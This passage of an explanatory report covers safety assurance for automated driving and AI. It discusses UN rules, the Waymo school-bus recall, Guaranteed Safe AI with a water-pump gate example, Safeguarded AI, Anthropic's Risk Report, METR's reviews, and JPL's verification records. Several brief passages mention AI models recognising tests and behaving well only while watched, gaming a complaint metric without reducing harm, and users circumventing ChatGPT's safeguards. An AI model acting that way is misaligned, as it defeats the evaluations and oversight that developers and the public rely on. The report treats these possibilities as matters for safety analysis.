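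The thresholds are disputed. The draft counted an injury if someone received "medical attention", which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears would include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also points out that a minor knock can disable a sensor, so that the car needs towing. Consumer Reports, by contrast, worries that a list of crashes provides too little information. It wants regulators to learn whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether a remote assistant was involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven, which they need to calculate a crash rate.

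Crashes are also rare and come too late to serve as warnings. An October 2026 European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, examines earlier signs of danger, such as following too closely. It tests how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, using a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front did best, with a score of 0.883, which means it ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure would help with many common collisions, but it cannot detect a car that breaks a traffic rule with plenty of space around it.

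### A competent and careful human driver

The general standard requires the automated system to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". Under the EU's 2022 definition, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN standard is stricter because many manually driven vehicles have drivers who are neither competent nor careful.

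The obvious evidence is a comparison of crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Suppose that drunk, tired or distracted people drive 10% of the miles and cause 40% of the crashes. The other drivers then cause 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, so their rate is

4.06 × 0.6/0.9 = 2.7 crashes per million miles.

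Waymo would still do better than this stricter comparison group, although the 10% and 40% are invented and the difference in road types remains. A bigger problem is that such figures come too late for a decision on release. The EU regulation, as issued in 2022, gave an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to rely on argument even for this target.

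Another approach is to compare the system with a model of a good driver in a specific situation. UN Regulation 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping, contains such a model for when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, by 5.5 metres while it builds up and by 3.9 metres after that. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 21 metres. An automated car that crashes in this situation fails the comparison if the gap was 25 metres, but not if it was 10 metres.

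A reference driver gives a clear answer before release, but only for situations that someone has modelled, and a formula for reaction times doesn't show how a careful driver would treat a hesitating pedestrian. Manufacturers can instead list what careful drivers do, such as slowing down near a playground, and test whether the car does it. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows reference drivers, lists of behaviour, or both, and does not presume that any approach is better. Manufacturers must explain their choice and carefully select any data about human drivers.

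Industry and consumer groups both find the standard too vague. Consumer Reports considers the comparison with a human driver sound as a general idea but insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that no one can currently quantify the standard, and quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Until they do, the Alliance would rather rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. But that is no easier to measure, and it is hard to know what "unreasonable" means without a comparison with a human driver.

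### Argument instead of pass marks

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session report.

A safety case suits a driving system better than a fixed test does. A fixed test works for a seat belt because engineers know how belts fail and a belt can't be trained to pass, but a driving system can do well on published scenarios because its developers trained it on them. A motorway lorry and a taxi in a mapped district also need different tests, and a safety case lets each manufacturer make its argument for its own conditions. There was also no agreed method of testing to write into law. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025)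 describes the huge literature on the subject as fragmented, with no unified approach to validation.

One drawback is that two authorities could look at the same evidence and reach different decisions. The rules ask for "reasonable" coverage of "reasonably foreseeable" situations and let the manufacturer set the numbers, which it has an interest in keeping low. From the manufacturers' side, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that a manufacturer can never be certain it has tested enough. It adds that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth required, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeals. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but its point about capacity is serious, because an assessor who can't follow the simulation evidence will end up checking only whether the documents are complete.

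Reviewers are the main protection against this, but people disagree about who they should be. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases would become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA (2026), the association of American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wants third-party review and public summaries. The carmakers want to be allowed to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate, because outsiders would see trade secrets. York's wildfire study is slight evidence against the carmakers' position, since only an outside team discovered that the network failed in cities.

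Some of the draft's requirements are absolute. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and it "shall comply with traffic rules". The carmakers call the first unachievable, because sensors can be blocked and pedestrians can step out without warning. A car that could not have avoided a pedestrian did not cause the collision, so the wording already allows for that case. It doesn't allow for a blocked sensor, and no manufacturer can promise that one will never lead to a crash. The carmakers also argue that American traffic laws can't serve as an objective federal standard, because they differ between states and often call for judgement. This is true of a rule such as driving at a speed suitable for the conditions, but the argument is much less convincing for a rule such as stopping at a red light.

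Fixed tests for a few clear rules could be used alongside the safety case, and they would be popular. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that driverless cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as human drivers do.

### Guidance, American consultation and Chinese tests

The rules' effect will depend heavily on how authorities interpret them. The drafting group has written a guidance document that explains the rules and gives examples but creates no new obligations. It submitted a draft in May 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a later version, dated 13 November, for the World Forum's session of 16–20 November. Canada, France and Japan co-chair a series of workshops on putting the rules into practice, which began in October.

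The group is already planning amendments. Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, which makes it difficult to find the cause of an accident. Using a single model also removes the boundaries between components that contracts and component-by-component safety arguments depend on. The European Commission has proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Automated vehicles pose this risk, unlike human drivers, because the same software update can reach all of them.

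NHTSA asked for public comments on the Global Technical Regulation in January 2026. In July it opened a second consultation, on updating its voluntary guidance. That consultation runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. The proposed chapters of the guidance cover safety cases, safety management, new testing methods and obeying the laws of different jurisdictions. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, but expects it to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

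China's representative told the working group in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft with additional and more specific provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes one Chinese method for checking compliance with traffic rules, which combines simulation, track and road tests and has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria. Such a long list gives assessors definite criteria to check, but developers can also train for them, so a good score would need support from tests that the developers haven't seen.

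### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a driverless Waymo taxi passing a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while it let children off. The taxi approached from the side and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, reported about 20 similar violations by early December, some after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles that month. Reports from Austin continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

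The broken requirement was a state traffic law. Every American state makes it illegal to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, although details such as the treatment of divided roads vary. NHTSA had no federal standard for how an automated system must drive, so it treated the matter as a possible safety defect. Under the UN text, passing the bus would have directly breached the duty to comply with traffic rules. The carmakers' objection to that duty is weak here because the central rule is clear enough to test.

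The UN scheme's best chance of preventing this would have come before approval, when an authority would have seen Waymo's test evidence. The authority could have asked how many encounters with stopped buses the tests included, from which directions, and how often the car set off again too early. But someone would have had to think of school buses. That would be more likely with the channel AAMVA has requested, through which local authorities could tell operators about school zones.

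A confirmatory test would need only one parked bus with its stop arm out, but it could easily miss the fault. A car that fails in one encounter out of 100 has an 82% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. A test with the bus straight ahead might also miss a fault that appears when the car comes from the side. The taxi in Atlanta would have passed a test that ends once the car has stopped.

After release, the problem came to light through a bystander and cameras on buses. The UN rules treat a failure to meet the requirements as reportable, even without a crash. But if a car's software wrongly classifies proceeding as allowed, the car won't necessarily record a violation, and the measures based on following distance wouldn't detect one. The EU regulation defines monitoring to include data from other sources as well as the manufacturer's own, and that outside data would matter here. A manufacturer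 would need a quick way to receive reports from schools and to search its recordings for similar cases.

The scheme could have made the most difference after the first repair. A manufacturer must keep its safety case valid when the software changes, so an authority could have asked for evidence that the update worked, including tests of the situations in the Austin recordings, before accepting that the problem was solved. American regulators can also demand information during an investigation, but by then the cars are already on the road, and the regulators have no approved safety case to compare it with.

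The case also raises a problem for the human-driver standard. Waymo's crash rate was well below that of human drivers throughout this period, and the school-bus violations barely affected it because the taxis did not hit any children. A manufacturer relying on crash statistics alone could claim to meet the standard while its cars repeatedly did something a competent and careful driver would not do. A test of behaviour would have counted each violation as a failure.

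## Guaranteed Safe AI: the same parts applied to general-purpose AI

The United Nations rules cover one task, driving, in conditions that the manufacturer has to describe. A general-purpose AI model might be used both to write software and to plan a chemistry experiment, and its developers can't list everything users will ask of it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that powerful AI systems nevertheless need mathematical guarantees. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Sanjit Seshia of the verified-AI programme.

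They doubt that testing can provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
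- A verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Formally, the policy π is the rule by which the AI chooses actions, m is the world model, and the specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of π and m. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

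### A gate for a water pump

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. Every hour it proposes a setting, u, between 0 and 3, which is the number of metres of water the pump will add in that hour. The town uses d metres. If the level is h now, an hour later it will be

h + u − d, where 0.5 ≤ d ≤ 2.

This is the world model. It gives a range for d without probabilities, because the engineers don't know how likely each value is. The specification is that the level must stay between 1 and 9 metres. A gate between the AI and the pump accepts a setting only with a proof that the level will stay within these limits whatever the town uses:

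h + u − 2 ≥ 1 and h + u − 0.5 ≤ 9.

If the level is 8 metres and the AI proposes adding 2, the water could reach 9.5 metres, so the gate rejects the setting. If the AI proposes adding 1, the level will end up between 7 and 8.5 metres, and the gate accepts it.

The engineers also have to prove that the tank can never reach a level from which every setting is unsafe. They can do this with a backup rule that adds 2 metres if the level is below 3 metres and otherwise adds nothing. This rule satisfies both inequalities from any level between 1 and 9 metres. If the gate uses it whenever the AI's proposal fails, the tank stays within its limits indefinitely. With a weaker pump that could add only 1.5 metres an hour, the proof would fail, because the level could fall from 1.2 metres to 0.7 even with the pump at full power.

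The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its settings, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, trained to pump when electricity is cheap. But the proof does depend on the world model. A tank that starts at 3 metres with an approved setting of 1 will be empty after an hour if a water main bursts and the tank loses 4 metres in that time, even though the proof is still valid.

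Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. A monitor would soon detect the burst main, but the backup rule adds at most 2 metres an hour, so it couldn't keep up. A backup needs to work under weaker assumptions than the main system, as it does in the paper's driving example.

### Levels of assurance

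For each part, the paper ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Learned models of cause and effect, either tested against scientists' own models or fully audited by experts | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics, or a specification that must hold in every possible world |
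| Specification (0–7) | None, the judgement of a panel of people, or plain language interpreted by an AI | Hand-written rules for limited properties, logic with learned concepts, or AI-written parts that people have audited | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties, or everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or tests of increasing variety | Automated searches for failures, some of which would eventually cover every input | Known coverage after a limited time, a proven limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

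Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. VerifAI's search for failures is roughly level 4. The inspection rover's battery proof reached level 9, but its specification was limited and its battery model was unchecked. A strong verifier can't compensate for a weak world model, so describing a system by its highest level would be misleading.

The top level for world models, which requires safety in every possible world, suits statements about a program's output. An engineer can prove that a sorting program always puts names in order without modelling anything outside the computer. This approach won't work for proving that a medical recommendation is harmless, because that depends on the patient.

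### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, led a British attempt to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs ambitious research, funds the work, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", which would do for many tasks what the gate does for the pump.

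The plan had three areas. The first would produce a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs. The second would develop the machine learning, and ARIA intended to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation for this work. The third would apply the results.

In late 2025, ARIA began to move away from the machine-learning area, which it later cancelled. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, took over the programme. In its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change. AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18 million into tools that would let AI agents write and check proofs at scale. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

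The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its demonstrations are still to come. Ammann defines success as "credible proof points" on systems that matter, but the thesis describes none that the programme has completed. Its main precedent is HACMS, an earlier American military research programme. Formally verified software from HACMS, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software harder to attack, but the proofs covered programs with defined functions, so they don't show that a gatekeeper could control a general-purpose AI.

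The tools are also ambitious. Ammann wants a common mathematical foundation for differential equations, random processes, electronic circuits and neural networks, so that engineers can combine models written in different notations. As in RoboStar, specialists would keep their own notations and the foundation would connect them, but this foundation would have to cover far more kinds of system than RoboStar's.

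### Can anyone model the world well enough?

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated and chaotic to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies.

First, a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, and the AI provably meets its specification in the model, then it meets the specification for n real steps with a probability of at least

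(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the water tank, suppose the model has at most one chance in 10,000 of being wrong in any hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the guarantee is only 42%. To guarantee 99%, the hourly chance would have to be about one in 870,000. Supporting that figure from data alone would take about 300 years of observation without a mismatch, by the 3/n rule. The proof removes any doubt about the gate's reasoning, but it doesn't make evidence for the model any easier to collect.

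Engineers can also widen the model. If they assume the town may use up to 4 metres an hour, the gate's calculation covers the burst main. But the pump adds at most 3, so no controller can keep the tank from running low and no proof is possible. The failed proof shows that the town needs a bigger pump. Widening the model is less helpful when it has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the AI is safe for all of them. For a chatbot's users, a realistic set would include someone who misuses almost any advice, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every answer.

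Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems could reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is a reasonable point about prediction, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A system pursuing one plan needs to predict only what affects that plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every action the system might propose. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form no one can audit.

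The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That would have helped in the pedestrian example, which assumed a dry road without saying so. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and people may trust it more because it comes with a proof.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The pump's specification takes one line, but a rule that a chatbot must "never give harmful advice" would need a detailed model of what happens after the user reads the answer. Forbidding only advice that the AI believes is harmful would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Engineers could use something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one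 when it becomes a target.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm. They give each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and set a default value for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a patient takes a drug that an AI recommends and has an outcome worth 0.6, when another drug would have led to 0.8. The AI has harmed the patient if the default is 0.7, the result a good doctor usually achieves, but not if it is 0.5, the result without treatment. The definition is precise, but somebody still has to choose the default, which determines whether the outcome counts as harm. The paper presents the definition as only a starting point.

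The paper's replies to the objection are mostly practical. Many useful specifications are narrow, such as a rule that a DNA synthesiser must never make certain listed pathogens. Engineers can specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify its parts, as the Berkeley researchers did for pedestrians. AI can also propose specifications and find cases where two candidates differ. Finally, most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for.

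The narrow specifications are the most convincing reply, but they cover only part of the problem. A list of known pathogens won't include a new one. To recognise it, the synthesiser would need a model of how molecular structure causes disease, and the laws of physics alone don't supply that. The last reply is fair as a comparison between research programmes, but it doesn't make a guarantee about harm any easier to obtain.

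### The falling cost of proof

The third objection is that proofs take too much work. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software required a lot of highly specialised work, but they expected AI to take over much of it. People wouldn't need to understand the resulting proofs, because a small, trusted program could check them. They also argued that most of the work would come at the start, since engineers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system.

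Events have strongly supported the first part of this reply. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had written its results entirely in Lean, a proof assistant. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

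According to HeadTopics' Japanese news summary, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

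Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines. It is a level 9 proof on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper's scale, and it shows that confidence doesn't require level 10, which is a proof people can read.

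The cost objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024, at least for finding and checking proofs. It still partly applies to neural networks. Ammann warns that it may not be feasible to prove by conventional means that a network keeps a power grid stable. A possible alternative is a certificate, a function that works like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the energy never rises, the ball can't climb over the rim, so nobody needs to calculate its path. AI could search for such a function, and a simpler program could check it.

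### What a proof can't check

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof, because even a flawless proof of the wrong statement would not have proved the hypothesis. Experts had already carefully examined the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

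In engineering, the equivalent of the statement includes the world model. Mathematicians define the prime numbers, so a correct definition can't turn out to be inaccurate, but the claim that a town uses at most 2 metres of water an hour could be true for ten years and false the day a main bursts. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can easily prove that the pump's gate works, but somebody has to measure how much water the town uses.

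The same gap exists in ordinary software. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. They use testing to connect the proof to the production code even though they have all of that code, whereas a model of a tank or a patient has no code to be compared with.

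Ammann similarly concludes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to focus on scrutinizing the specifications and assumptions. Safeguarded AI is funding tools to help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. This will be especially important if AI also writes the world model, because a convenient assumption, such as that a town never uses much water, makes a proof easier to find, and the proof checker would accept the proof.

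Faster proofs help engineers correct a model. When a monitor shows that the town can use 2.5 metres an hour, they can change one number and ask for a new proof that afternoon. If each proof took a specialist several months, they would be tempted to keep the old number.

### How developers assess general-purpose models now

Current assessments of general-purpose AI look more like safety cases than proofs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of July. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, bases its argument on eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The commentary *Anthropic's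 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

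An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities stops holding as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

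The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Even so, METR's readers have to rely on its judgement of evidence they can't see, whereas a reader of a Lean proof can run the checker without permission.

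Anthropic's argument also has no equivalent of the pump's equations. Its claims use terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which can't be combined by calculation, and several claims could fail for the same reason. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, good behaviour would be weaker evidence than it seems, both in this year's tests and in those of earlier models. Anthropic wrote in November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval", or model test, "behind it" (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

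Guaranteed safe AI can't yet replace this kind of argument, because nobody has a world model or a definition of harm broad enough for everything these models do, but it could strengthen parts of the argument. For example, engineers might prove that an AI agent's software enclosure prevents it from sending data outside. Unlike an argument from limited capabilities, that proof would still apply to a more capable agent, as long as the hardware behaved as the engineers assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

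## What keeps engineering teams apart: the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and surveys of practice

To combine a proof, a simulation and a track test, engineers first have to find all three and work out what each covers. This can be hard even within one organisation. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds spacecraft and Mars rovers for NASA, requires every project to verify each of its requirements explicitly. But for years it let projects record this work however they liked, as long as an independent auditor could in theory find the evidence.

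*Developing a Unified Verification and Validation Activity Standard at JPL* (Vierlboeck, Oaida and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 missions and instruments used a total of 511 different fields and 20 types of record in the same requirements database from the mid-2010s until 2023. One project might have "verification activities" where another had "verification items" or "test cases".

Vierlboeck and colleagues suggest two main causes. JPL's previous database allowed little customisation, and its training courses taught people how to manage requirements as well as how to use the software. The replacement let each project define its own fields, and JPL didn't update the training. Engineers also disagreed about where evidence belonged. Some kept it in a record of each verification activity, while others attached it to the requirement. New projects then treated whatever their staff had done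 before as normal. The researchers stress that JPL still knew how to verify a spacecraft, but had lost consistency from one project to the next.

### A common record

JPL's move to another database, Jama, gave its engineers a chance to start again. In 2024 a group of them began looking for a common approach, and 29 people later took part in four three-hour workshops over two months. They listed the information they needed when planning, carrying out and auditing verification, and voted on which uses mattered most. Then they matched fields to those uses and voted again, putting fields without a majority on a list for later. Finally, they went through a prototype field by field.

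All records in the new format share core fields, including an identifier, an owner, a status, a schedule and the evidence. The five record types cover tests, analyses, inspections, demonstrations and reviews of a design. An earlier format with a single type worked badly because tests and analyses need different information. For instance, a test record includes the venue, while an analysis record has an optional template for the method, assumptions, acceptance criteria and limitations.

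Two kinds of link connect the records. "Verified By" links a requirement to the activities that verify it, and "Executed In" links a test or demonstration to its venue, such as a laboratory, field site or simulation environment. The database can use these links to find requirements that have no verification planned. When someone changes a requirement, the database flags the linked activities for review. The format therefore does well on tracing requirements to tests and helps engineers track the effects of changes.

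Projects can switch off record types they don't need and define their own options for some fields. Some, for example, identify the person responsible for an activity by name, and others by role. This flexibility probably made the format easier to accept, but it also preserves some of the old differences. A search across projects for one engineer's work would miss the projects that list only roles.

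### Matching records, different meanings

Suppose a rover must stop within half a metre of receiving a stop command, on slopes of up to 15 degrees. One team tests this in a sand pit and measures 0.4 metres. Another simulates it and also gets 0.4 metres. Both teams fill in every field of their records, link them to the requirement and set the status to "Complete", so a manager sees a fully verified requirement.

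But the test team measured from the moment the brakes engaged, 0.3 seconds after the command. At half a metre per second, the rover travels another 15 centimetres in that time, so its stopping distance is 0.55 metres and it fails. The sand pit may also have been level. The common format makes such problems easier to find, because the record identifies the sand pit and leads to the measurements, but someone still has to read them and notice the problems.

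JPL's teams have agreed on where to record results, which is much easier than agreeing on what those results mean. RoboStar attempts the harder task by giving its notations exact mathematical definitions. A team with such definitions would still benefit from a shared record, because people need to be able to find its results.

### The first projects

New JPL projects now start with the common format. Some existing projects have tried moving their records into it, and others may keep their old formats or use both during the change. Vierlboeck and colleagues don't name the pilot projects or say how many there are. They report that early adopters found it easier to pass knowledge between projects, and they expect "significant time savings" in writing documents, but they give no measurements of either.

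In a survey after the workshops, 85% of respondents agreed that all of JPL's missions could use the format. This is encouraging, but the respondents had helped to design it, and the paper doesn't report how many of them replied. A better test would be how long an auditor takes to find the evidence for a requirement, or how many requirements reach a final review without evidence. Since projects are adopting the format at different times, JPL could compare those that have it with those that don't on these measures.

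### VALU3S: a catalogue of methods

VALU3S, a European project with 41 industrial and academic partners, classified the methods that engineers use to assess automated systems. Agirre, Yazici and colleagues (2022), in *Multidimensional Framework for Characterizing Verification and Validation of Automated Systems*, describe each method or tool by eight properties:

- where the evaluation takes place, such as a laboratory, a test track or a public road
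- whether it relies on experiment or analysis, and how formal any analysis is
- whether it examines software, hardware or a model
- whether the tool is open-source or proprietary
- the stage of development
- whether the component senses, makes decisions or acts
- the type of requirement, such as safety, cybersecurity or privacy
- how to measure any improvement, for example by time saved or accidents prevented.

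The project covered six industries, and its online catalogue held 55 methods, 29 tools and 193 test cases in 2022. A railway engineer looking for a safety analysis method could find one that another partner had used on a medical device for measuring muscle relaxation. This is useful because each industry has its own terms and customs, so engineers in one industry can easily overlook a suitable method from another.

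Readers can't use the catalogue to check whether someone used a method correctly or whether two results agree. It would list the BERT 2 team's PRISM model under formal analysis and their trials with volunteers under testing, so the two would look like independent evidence. But the model's failure rates came from the trials, and none of the eight properties would show that.

Agirre and colleagues compared VALU3S with five earlier classifications on five tasks, such as finding tools for a given kind of component. They judged that VALU3S fully supported every task and that none of the others fully supported any. However, the project's own partners had defined the tasks. The team planned to try out the catalogue with independent users but had not yet done so.

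### SysML: links through the design

The Systems Modeling Language (SysML) is a standard set of diagrams for describing a system's requirements, parts, behaviour and tests in one connected model. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, first adopted it in 2007. JPL used SysML to define its record format independently of any database, but engineers can also use it to model the system itself.

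*Model-Based Systems Engineering Framework for SysML-Driven Design of Autonomous UAVs* (Angadi, Budda and colleagues, 2026) links an autonomous drone's requirements to its design and tests. Every requirement has an identifier, an acceptance criterion and a verification method. For example, the requirement that the drone return home when its battery is low is linked to a change of operating mode in one diagram, the power-management system in another, and a planned test. An engineer who replaces the battery monitor can follow these links to find the requirements and tests to recheck.

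A tool can check such a model for gaps, such as a requirement without a test, and work through any equations in it. Suppose the drone flies up to 3 kilometres from home, uses 1% of its battery every 200 metres and turns back when 20% is left. The return flight takes 15%, so the design passes. If a headwind doubles consumption on the way back, the drone needs 30% and runs out of power a kilometre from home. The check will reveal this only if someone has put wind into the model. As Nolte and Maurer (2025) point out in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, modelling can help keep engineers' documents consistent but can't ensure that they are complete.

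Angadi and colleagues also maintain the links between the design and the planned robot software by hand. They have not yet run a simulation or flown the drone, so their model contains test plans but no results. It shows that SysML can organise the work, but not yet that this makes the drone safer or saves time.

Version 2 of SysML should allow more automatic checking. OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) announced the new version and a standard interface through which other tools can exchange information with a model. According to MBSE4U's *NextGenSysML Part 10* (2019), a blog post about the plans for version 2, a "verification case" would record a check's objectives, success criteria and methods, much as JPL's records do.

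Version 2 also has a more formal definition, and *Towards the Formal Verification of SysML v2 Models* (2025) describes five tools that can analyse its models formally. An engineer who uses several of them faces the same question as RoboStar did, whether the tools all interpret a model the same way. Many teams will also have to wait for version 2, since OMG expects version 1 to remain in use for several years, according to its *Systems Modeling Language™ (SysML®)* page.

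### A survey of developers

There is little evidence on how widely engineers use such structures. The survey in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* by Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) is one of the few sources, but its data come from April to June 2019. Of the 129 people who started it, 110 had relevant experience. Many skipped the later questions, and only 32 to 41 answered each question on verification and certification. About 40% of respondents worked in the space industry and 9% in the car industry. Just 12% of the autonomous components they described used machine learning, so the results may not apply well to today's systems.

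Automated analysis of models accounted for only 3% of the methods that respondents reported using on autonomous components, compared with 20% for simulation-based testing and 19% for testing parts of the software separately and together. These must be percentages of all the answers, not of people, because respondents could choose several methods and no number of the 34 respondents gives 20% (six would be 18% and seven would be 21%). If respondents chose three methods each on average, about three of them, or 9%, reported using automated analysis. It was still rare, though probably less rare than 3% suggests.

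The results for other questions are counts of people. Eight of 33 respondents (24%) used tools to verify their models, and 18 of 32 had specifically checked the autonomous functions. The first result is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 41% by the Wilson formula. That range assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 authors of research papers. People who publish on autonomy may well use formal tools more than most developers do.

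SysML made up only 5% of the replies about modelling standards, and 48% of respondents used no standard. Only 19% had specifically checked the software and other material they reused, while 25% reported bugs caused by reuse. The British Verifiability Node has proposed a "verified autonomy store", which would address this problem if developers used it. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out what has changed.

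### Reviews of research

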